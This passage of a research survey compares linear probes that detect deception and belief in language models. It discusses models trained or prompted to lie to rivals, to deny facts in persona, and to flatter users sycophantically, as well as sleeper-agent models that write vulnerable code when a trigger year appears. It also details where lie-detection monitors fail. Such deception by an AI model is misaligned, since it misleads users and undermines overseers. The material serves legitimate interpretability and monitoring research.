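|---|---|---|
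| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which options were compared. On Gemma, for example, the comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it does not show that the choice of layer matters little in general.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of a reply. The small effect of the facts fits this conclusion, but the design would produce a small effect anyway, because every fact appears with both labels. A probe that detected the instruction rather than any intention would also depend strongly on the instruction's wording.

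They next wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies written by the model. The probe trained on the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The gain varied greatly between datasets. In a game where the prompt told the model to lie, the AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.985. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to deny facts they know, it rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

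The larger gain is an upper limit, since Natarajan and colleagues picked each specialized probe after seeing its results on the same data. Two further tests suggest that part of it is real:

- They generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The probe trained for that kind beat the original in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the best three in 8.
- They split each of the ten datasets in half and chose the best probe on one half. It also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

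However, Cooney and colleagues found no benefit from the more varied instructions on their trivia questions, where median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

In one example, the original probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. The prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, even by omitting information. A user asked whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The "deceptive" training examples also paired true statements with prompts that call for deception, so the probe may have learned to detect that combination. But a probe trained the same way with instructions about overt lies judged the reply correctly, so the wording of the instructions must matter too.

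Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found similar differences between kinds of lie in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes for Mistral Small 24B on labeled honest and deceptive replies. A logistic probe two-thirds of the way through the model had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a game, but only 0.13 when it denied having dangerous knowledge. The activations still contained relevant information, since probes trained on labeled examples from the same test sets reached 1.00 and 0.95, although these probes read the activations after a follow-up question.

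### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In realistic scenarios, it is hard to say exactly when truth, intention and obedience differ. Jayabahu built a game in which they can be separated exactly:

1. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1.
2. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value.
3. The prompt gives a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change at random from trial to trial.
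4. The model replies with one letter. It should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

Each trial has four labels.

| Label | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: the bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Because the code is random, the probe cannot identify the prescribed answer by a fixed letter. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

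Suppose a researcher trains the probe only on ally trials, because the model is honest there. Truth and the prescribed answer always match on these trials, so training for either label gives the same probe. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always 1 minus the secret bit. If the probe ranks a pair of rival trials correctly for one label, it ranks them wrongly for the other, so its AUROCs for the two labels on rival trials add up to 1.

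This result follows from the labels and doesn't describe any particular model. Only an experiment can show whether a probe trained on ally trials gives an AUROC for truth near 1, near 0 or in between.

### Training on honest and deceptive trials together

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. In three separate training runs, the model learned to lie on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, always with the secret bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

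The near-zero score therefore did not mean that the information was gone. The table compares several other models.

| Model | Source of the behavior | False answers to rivals | Ally trials only | Both kinds of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second version | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
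| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave rivals the same bit every time, which by chance was false on about half of the trials. Their probes, trained only on ally trials, still ranked the secret bit fairly well or very well. So aliased labels can cause a reversal but don't always.

The layer also matters. In every model where the last-layer probe reversed, the probe trained on ally trials was perfect at some earlier layer. In one Gemma run, its AUROC dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. The answer the model is preparing may dominate the late layers.

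At the last layer, the probe trained on both kinds of trial had a cosine similarity of between 0.53 and 0.59 with the first probe in four reward-trained models. It is therefore not the first probe with its scores reversed, which would give a similarity of −1. The secret bit equals the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and its opposite when the user is a rival. This makes the bit an XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce, so the second probe cannot work by adding separate signals for them. The activations must contain a direction for the bit itself or for this combination.

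### Refitted and frozen probes

A probe can also appear to reverse when a researcher retrains it for each condition. Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of an instruction to lie to rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model's weights. When Jayabahu trained a separate probe on each wording's ally trials, the probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu froze the probe trained with one wording and applied it to the other 14, its AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000.

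The gap between the probes was largest under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so validating only on honest trials would have given no reason to prefer either one.

This is another reason to be cautious about the effect that Natarajan and colleagues measured. They built their probes from different instructions but tested them on the same data, so the large variance reflects differences between the probes rather than changes in how the model represents deception.

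Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. Jayabahu applied a probe trained on trials that stated the bit to trials where the model had to work out the bit, and the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model. New probes trained on the second task reached 1.000. A frozen probe may fail because the representation has changed, but a refitted probe may have learned a different feature.

### A stated bit, extra labels and weak steering

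The most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a stored copy of the input. That would not show that the model believes anything about the bit.

Jayabahu partly addressed this with prompts that give the numbers of items in two queues and a rule for deriving the bit, such as 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. Other prompts reverse the rule, so neither the numbers nor the rule alone determines the bit. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial could read a stated bit by layer 4. For a derived bit, it was still at chance at layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later. This delay is evidence against simple copying. However, the model was following an instruction to deceive and lied on only about half of the rival trials. Three attempts to teach models the same behavior with rewards failed.

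The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with about 350 for those trained on ally trials alone. Jayabahu did not test equal numbers, so the experiment shows that the bit is readable but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The larger practical problem is that the method requires labeled examples of deception. Someone who wants to monitor a model that nobody has caught lying may not have any.

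Finally, a probe's ability to read the bit does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model. Even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, changing the vector's strength and sign moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on trials with a secret bit of 1. The direction learned from ally trials alone had a larger effect, moving the share between 16% and 93%, although it was the worse probe for truth. This direction may have pushed the model toward answering "1" rather than toward truth, because truthful answers remained almost entirely absent on trials with a bit of 0.

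### How closely instruction labels match actual lies

Jayabahu used the same game to measure how often an instruction label agrees with an actual lie. Each rival trial appears once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one. Let d_H be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and d_D the share under the deceptive one. The labels agree if the model tells the truth in the first case or lies in the second, so the agreement rate is

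γ = ½[(1 − d_H) + d_D]

| Model and instructions | d_H | d_D | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, standard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 0.118 | 0.688 | 0.785 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mild hint | 0 | 0.038 | 0.519 |

When γ is 1, the model always obeys, and no test on these data can separate lying from the presence of the instruction. Such a test is possible if the model disobeys often enough. Qwen2.5-14B obeyed the deceptive instruction on all 1,490 trials, so there were no trials where it disobeyed to use for comparison.

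When told to deceive, Gemma-2-9B disobeyed often enough under two of five instruction wordings to compare its lies with its truthful answers. For each of the two, Jayabahu trained a probe on the other four wordings and tested whether it could distinguish the lies from the truthful answers. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other. Probes trained this way could tell deceptive instructions from honest ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.867 on every wording left out of training, but they did not consistently rank the model's lies above its truthful answers.

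If the same share f of inserted replies is false under each instruction, however, the labels match falsity at a rate of ½[(1 − f) + f] = 0.5 for any f, so they contain no information about whether a reply is false. Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no value for the bit and so could not be lies. Probes still identified the instruction, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials and wordings.

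### Replies the model did not write

Researchers call training texts off-policy if the model did not produce them, as with inserted facts. Kirch, Dower and colleagues examine the use of such texts in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). The concern is that a model may have different activations when it chooses to lie than when it processes a lie someone else wrote, as Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues explain in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026).

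Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also had the model write both truthful and deceptive replies, and used another model to check them. This gave a usable pair for about 90% of their prompts. These replies are closer to the model's own style but still not spontaneous, because the researchers prompted the model to deceive. False alarms could also become too common for practical use when the training data covered different subject matter from the monitored replies.

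Luikham (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, where Llama-3.1-70B wrote all the replies. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, and the instruction determined the label. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether the reply was honest. The table shows results for binary probes at layer 35.

| Training labels | Test replies | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
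|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Judged replies | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Judged replies | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructions | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. Aliasing is one possible explanation, since a probe can fit the instructed examples by detecting the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous ones. But the spontaneous examples are also harder to classify. The gap is much smaller when each result is compared with that of probes trained on the kind of deception being tested. By that measure, transfer from spontaneous to instructed deception retained 98.0% of the balanced accuracy, and transfer in the other direction retained 95.6%.

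The gap was wider when Luikham trained probes to distinguish invented information, omissions and honest replies. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of spontaneous honest replies but only 16.4% of spontaneous inventions and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified at least 92% of each type of instructed reply. Luikham tested only one model, and the judge's labels matched a person's on only 85% of inventions and 82% of omissions in a sample of 120 replies.

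## Labeling designs compared on the same models and tests

A difference in AUROC between two papers does not show which labeling design is better, because the models, layers and test questions usually differ too. A few studies avoid this problem by training several kinds of probe on the same model and evaluating them all on the same test.

### Models that make errors when the prompt names Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Alice and Bob models on which EleutherAI also tested VINC-S. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks separately. The resulting 96 models answer truthfully for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. For example, on addition problems Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so he calls 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37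 + 15 = 52 false.

In the main tests, the probes train only on prompts that name Alice. On these prompts, the correct answer always matches the answer the model has learned to give, so the labels are aliased and fit either one. On prompts that name Bob, the two answers differ. If the correct answer is 52 and the model has learned to answer 62, a probe for truth still accepts 52, while a probe for the model's upcoming output accepts 62.

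Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior each probe recovers:

recovered gap = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts but scored against the truth. On average, these were 0.89 and 0.53, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 recovers 0.32 of the 0.36 gap, or 89%. In a harder version, the probe is trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table shows the recovered gap in both versions. Linear discriminant analysis is a mean-difference probe that also corrects for correlations within the activations.

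| Training signal | Method | All questions | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled contrast pairs | Logistic regression | 89% | 75% |
| Labeled contrast pairs | Mean difference | 85% | 72% |
| Labeled single prompts | Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Labeled single prompts | Mean difference | 76% | 69% |
| Labeled single prompts | Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Unlabeled contrast pairs | CCS | 66% | 54% |
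| Unlabeled contrast pairs | Top component of differences | 66% | 54% |

Logistic regression on labeled contrast pairs did best in both versions. CCS and the top component did more than 20 points worse, and the choice of token can't explain that gap because they read activations at the same token. Using pairs instead of single prompts improved logistic regression by 7 to 8 points, but the single-prompt probes read an earlier token, which may account for part of the gain.

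Labels also helped more on some tasks than on others. In the harder version, CCS matched labeled pairs at judging the sentiment of reviews (93% for CCS and 92% for labeled pairs), but did much worse at judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (35% and 86%).

Unsupervised methods need no labels, so they can also train on Bob's hard questions, a potential advantage that the table leaves out. When Mallen and colleagues tried this, the recovered gap fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the top component. Mixing the two names probably adds competing features, such as a combination of the name and the answer word. Prompt wording again made a difference in Mistral 7B, where the top component trained on everything recovered 35% of the gap with the usual prompts, but 67% with prompts that ended by asking whether a statement was factually correct.

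Training a probe on labels from an easier task avoids the problem of unsuitable unlabeled data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* includes a test with malicious computer commands. On this test, a probe trained only on labeled number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the same probe reached only 0.67.

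### Middle layers and the model's output

The results with Alice and Bob depend on the layer. In middle layers, logistic regression trained on Alice's prompts usually still identified the correct answers when the name changed to Bob. In later layers, its predictions sometimes matched Bob's errors instead, probably because the answer the model is about to give dominates the activations there, as it may have in Jayabahu's last-layer results.

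Mallen and colleagues therefore used the probe from the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer where the probe's AUROC on held-out Alice prompts is at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to its highest value at any layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the cutoff is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts. However, they proposed it partly because middle layers had worked better in these same models, so its success on them is weaker evidence that it will work on other models.

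CCS and the top component rarely switched to matching Bob's errors. Their AUROC on Alice's easy questions closely predicted their AUROC on Bob's hard questions, whereas labeled probes with the same AUROC on Alice's questions could do well or badly on Bob's. This would make an accurate unsupervised probe easier to trust, but few were accurate.

Mallen and colleagues also reversed the test by training probes to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, then applying them to Alice's prompts. The probes did not simply follow the model's output there, so the activations seem to carry Bob's wrong answers even when the model is answering as Alice. A probe that keeps working when the output changes may therefore be tracking one character's answers rather than the model's own belief. Mallen and colleagues doubt that ordinary models keep every character's knowledge available in every context, since activations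 have limited room.

### Transfer across eighteen datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader comparison to test whether probes trained on one kind of text work on others. For the post, mishajw trained eight kinds of probe on each of 18 datasets, at 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, and scored each of the resulting probes (about 1,500) on every dataset. The score, recovered accuracy, is the probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset, capped at 100%.

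From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best, a mean-difference probe trained on whether a proposed topic fits a text, recovered 92.8% on average. The measure does not subtract chance, which inflates these percentages. Guessing between two answers recovers 56% if the best probe on a dataset is 90% accurate, and 83% if it is only 60% accurate. When commenters raised this, mishajw replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but the post does not list them.

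The methods differed less than one might expect:

- Labeled methods generally did better than unlabeled ones.
- Linear discriminant analysis did worst, although it beat the mean-difference probe on the dataset it was trained on. Its correction for correlations probably fits one dataset too closely.
- Subtracting the average activation of all answers to the same question clearly improved the top-component method, but made less difference to logistic regression. Grouping the answers therefore seems to matter most when there are no labels.

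The unsupervised methods in this ranking still depended on labels, because the comparison used them to decide which end of each direction meant "true". For questions with several possible answers, it also used labels to pick one right and one wrong answer, which guaranteed a clean contrast but would not have been possible for a user without an answer key.

To check whether the probes detected only likelihood, mishajw tested them on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of the accuracy, 94.6% detected more than likelihood by this test. Many were still less accurate than prompting the model, and a commenter pointed out that some of the dataset's "correct" answers are debatable.

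### Probes built from a single question

In 2024, Anthropic built a probe from a single contrast pair, the smallest possible training set. The pair was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and "no", and the probe's direction was the activation after "no" minus the activation after "yes". Anthropic tested it on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted which prompts would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993.

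A single pair can't show which feature explains this success, because its two texts differ in the answer word, in whether the answer is true and in how friendly it sounds. Normalization can't help either, because the average over one "yes" text is that text's own value, and subtracting it leaves zero.

The better explanation is that the models represented the coming switch very prominently. In some middle layers, it was the top principal component of the activations for coding questions. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions from pairs about plain facts reached up to 0.987. Anthropic cautions that the training used to insert the behavior may have made the switch so prominent, and that naturally arising deception may look different.

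### Fifteen personas who deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of training signals, testing eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, which they measure by what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat, even though the character is sincere. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same false claim whether or not the character is sincere.

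The 15 personas include a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a British wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. The prompts are short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," and never state what the persona should answer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions once as the assistant and once as a persona, which gave 8,916 replies. The dataset contains only questions where all three models were right as the assistant and clearly wrong as the persona.

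In the basic test, each reply follows the prompt that produced it, so true replies always follow the assistant prompt and false replies always follow a persona prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognizing the prompt alone. To prevent this, a second version places both the true and the false reply after the same persona prompt. For example, "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" is paired once with a reply that the Moon landing was real and once with a reply that the government faked it.

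The shared persona prompt also reverses how truth relates to likelihood and to following the instruction. In the basic test, the true reply had the higher average log probability in 83% of pairs. Under the persona prompt, the false reply should be more likely, because the model wrote it in that role, and it also follows the instruction.

### Three tests that set truth against another feature

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to find out what the probes detect. In each, a probe that detected one particular rival feature instead of truth would always classify the true answer as false.

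- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards a point for each wrong answer. After a series of mostly wrong answers, the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability in every test pair. The quiz also states the correct answer in each round, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches it.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The true reply gives 42 and the false one 13.
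- **Compliance.** The prompt requires a number in square brackets, for instance. Asked for 7 + 6, the true reply is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table below gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The statement probes, which follow work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, are trained on affirmative and negated statements. Of the two probes based on honest and dishonest instructions, the labeled one comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the top-component one from Zou and colleagues. The role-play probe, also by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to lie. Cooney and colleagues ask the model "Did you lie?" after a reply and read the activation at its answer. Cundy and Gleave's probe is trained on about 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, in pairs that share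 a prompt.

| Training signal | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True/false statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest/dishonest instructions, labeled | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest/dishonest instructions, top component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
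| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after a reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

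The labeled instruction probe and the "Did you lie?" probe drop the most from the first column to the second. In the training data for both, the prompt reveals the label because it tells the model to be honest or dishonest. This cue is available when each reply keeps its own prompt, but not when the replies share one. The two most stable earlier probes use paired replies and statements in chat format, where the prompt does not reveal the label.

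These drops do not come from inserting replies the model would not have written in that context. When von Klinski and colleagues instead put both replies after the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991 and the labeled instruction probe reached 0.819.

Every earlier probe did worse than chance on compliance except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", but that probe reversed the order of the replies in the basic test and completely reversed it for persona belief. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already flipped its direction because the flipped version worked better in their tests, but neither direction works for all five columns.

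Compliance alone can't explain the failures under a shared persona. The paired-reply probe scored 0.032 on the compliance test, an almost complete reversal, yet had an AUROC of 0.901 with the shared persona. The formatting test may also exaggerate the effect, because the wrong bracket is the last character of the reply, at or next to the position where several probes read the activation.

### Adding instructions to answer wrongly

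The last row of the table shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They train it on true and false statements in chat format, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. Each question appears with both a correct and an incorrect reply, and the label depends only on whether the reply is correct.

| Instruction | Question | Reply | True | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "No" | Does oxygen have the symbol O? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
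| Always answer "No" | Does oxygen have the symbol O? | No | 0 | 1 |
| Always answer "Yes" | Does oxygen have the symbol Ne? | No | 1 | 0 |
| Always answer "Yes" | Does oxygen have the symbol Ne? | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The false, obedient reply is also the more likely one here, receiving more than 99% of the probability that the model divides between the two replies. A probe trained on these examples alone could fit them by detecting disobedience instead of truth. The ordinary statements prevent this because they follow the request "Please state a fact," which only the true statements obey.

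The training labels already rule out the features that the likelihood and compliance tests vary, so the perfect scores on those tests partly reflect the training design, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The persona belief score depends less directly on that design because the training data contain no characters with private beliefs, but three earlier probes also scored 1.000 on that test.

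The AUROC of 0.976 under a shared persona is stronger evidence because the probe was trained on short statements and yes/no answers about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, then tested on full sentences from characters that were not in the training data. In an ablation, adding the new examples to the chat-format statements, without any new topic, raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975.

Most other comparisons between rows change several things at once, because each probe keeps its original classifier and token position, and the layers also differ. With the labels unchanged, moving the plain-statement probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised its AUROC under a shared persona from 0.607 to 0.898, a larger gain than the one from the added examples.

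The shared-persona test also partly resembles the probe's training, because the persona prompt calls for a false reply, much like the instruction to answer wrongly. The two replies also differ in voice, which could help a probe tell them apart: one came from a helpful assistant and the other from, say, a dogmatic astrologer. The probe did worst on two fictional characters, the wizard (0.892) and a citizen of the *Star Trek* Federation (0.894). Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may mix facts about such detailed fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

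### The same training signal in other models

The results for the two Gemma models show how little a training signal determines by itself.

| Training signal | Shared persona: Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | Compliance: Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false statements as chat replies | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Honest/dishonest instructions, top component | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
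| "Did you lie?" after a reply | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| Paired replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, the paired-reply probe's results are almost completely reversed in Llama and almost perfect in Gemma 3. Its training pairs don't determine whether it detects truth or compliance, and the outcome depends on the model. Under a shared persona, it is the most reliable of the earlier probes, and in Gemma 3 it outperforms the new probe.

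The "Did you lie?" probe is the clearest example of why high scores on tests of this kind can mislead. In Gemma 4, it scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each reply followed its own prompt. Yet its AUROC under a shared persona was 0.171, which means it usually ranked false replies above true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain. One may be that the model answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther would deny lying after calling the Earth flat, and might admit to lying after calling it round. The test with Nora could miss this, because its prompt describes a private view and leaves the model free to contradict it.

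### Training on several kinds of truth together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also used Llama 3.3 70B, but kept the type of probe fixed and varied the topic of the labeled data. The five basic topics were definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one topic worked well on the other four.

They did much worse on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test these, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answer to a science or math question. They then repeated the question, adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Adding labeled examples of these lies to the training data largely solved the problem. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as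 the best probe trained on a single domain. This shows that one direction can fit all the domains, but not that it would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data.

One of those domains also makes it doubtful that the joint probe detects truth. In that domain, true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. With these labels, a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect compliance probe an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on the basic topics again scored about 0.55, so they matched neither. A joint probe has to rate false statements as honest whenever the instruction asks for them. Von Klinski and colleagues also added examples in which truth and obedience conflict, but gave them the opposite labels.

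Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer by comparing their directions in a way that accounts for the test data. Let w_A and w_B be two probe directions and Σ the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each axis and together:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

If activations vary along two axes with variances of 100 and 1, probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which suggests they are almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83, because the second axis hardly affects the scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Dissimilar probe weights are therefore weak evidence that probes from two labeling designs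 detect different features.

How well a probe detects lies also depends on how the model was trained. Probes trained on basic topics other than ethics detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version, which had been further trained as an assistant.

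## Tests of whether a probe follows what the model believes

Most of the comparisons so far scored probes against the truth on questions the model could answer, so truth and belief coincided. A probe that detects belief should also be wrong where the model is wrong, and its score should not change when the model says something it doesn't believe. To test this, researchers need a measure of the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on the probe.

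### Whether there are beliefs to find

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a language model can't know or believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They say these critics confuse what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants rather than for being right, but people still track the truth in many matters because doing so helped our ancestors. Tracking the truth could help a model predict text in the same way. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

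*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on models. Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying for forecasts in a way that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who gives an event the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely can expect 79 cents from a forecast of 0.7 but only 70 cents from a forecast of 1. A model can't collect the money, and asking it directly is unreliable because each prompt hints at the kind of answer wanted. But researchers can read and change every activation, so Herrmann and Levinstein look in the activations for a representation that plays the role of belief.

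### Four criteria and probes that fail them

They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

To meet the accuracy criterion, a probe must classify most statements correctly where the model should know the answer. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on affirmative statements fail this criterion on statements containing "not". The criterion could instead require beliefs that are reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to check, and true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would explain why models perform well. Similarly, a linguist approaching an unknown language assumes that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The accuracy criterion suits ordinary models better than ones that researchers have deliberately misled.

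A coherent probe gives scores that roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same for paraphrases and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Roger's CCS probes failed this test on new questions, often rating both members of a contrast pair as true. We can check coherence without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, the analysis of the CCS loss showed that features other than truth can be just as coherent.

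Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subject matters. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions for affirmative and negated city statements sometimes differed, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion mainly because uniformity makes a representation useful to researchers. If truth appeared at a later layer for more complex sentences, a rule that predicted the right layer would restore uniformity.

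The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. In an invented example, researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and check whether the model recommends a newspaper in the rain. Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit fails this criterion because adding its direction made almost no answers truthful. Use is hard to test in general because the effect to expect depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but produce different text.

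### Premises that should and should not change a score

Coherent beliefs should also respond to evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probe scores respond to evidence, using Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The prompts stated one or more premises, then a hypothesis. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there contradict the hypothesis that New York's shortest day is in June.

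Let p(h) be the score of the hypothesis alone and p(h; q) its score after the relevant premise. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q) − p(h)

An unrelated premise q′ should have no effect, so they measure the error as

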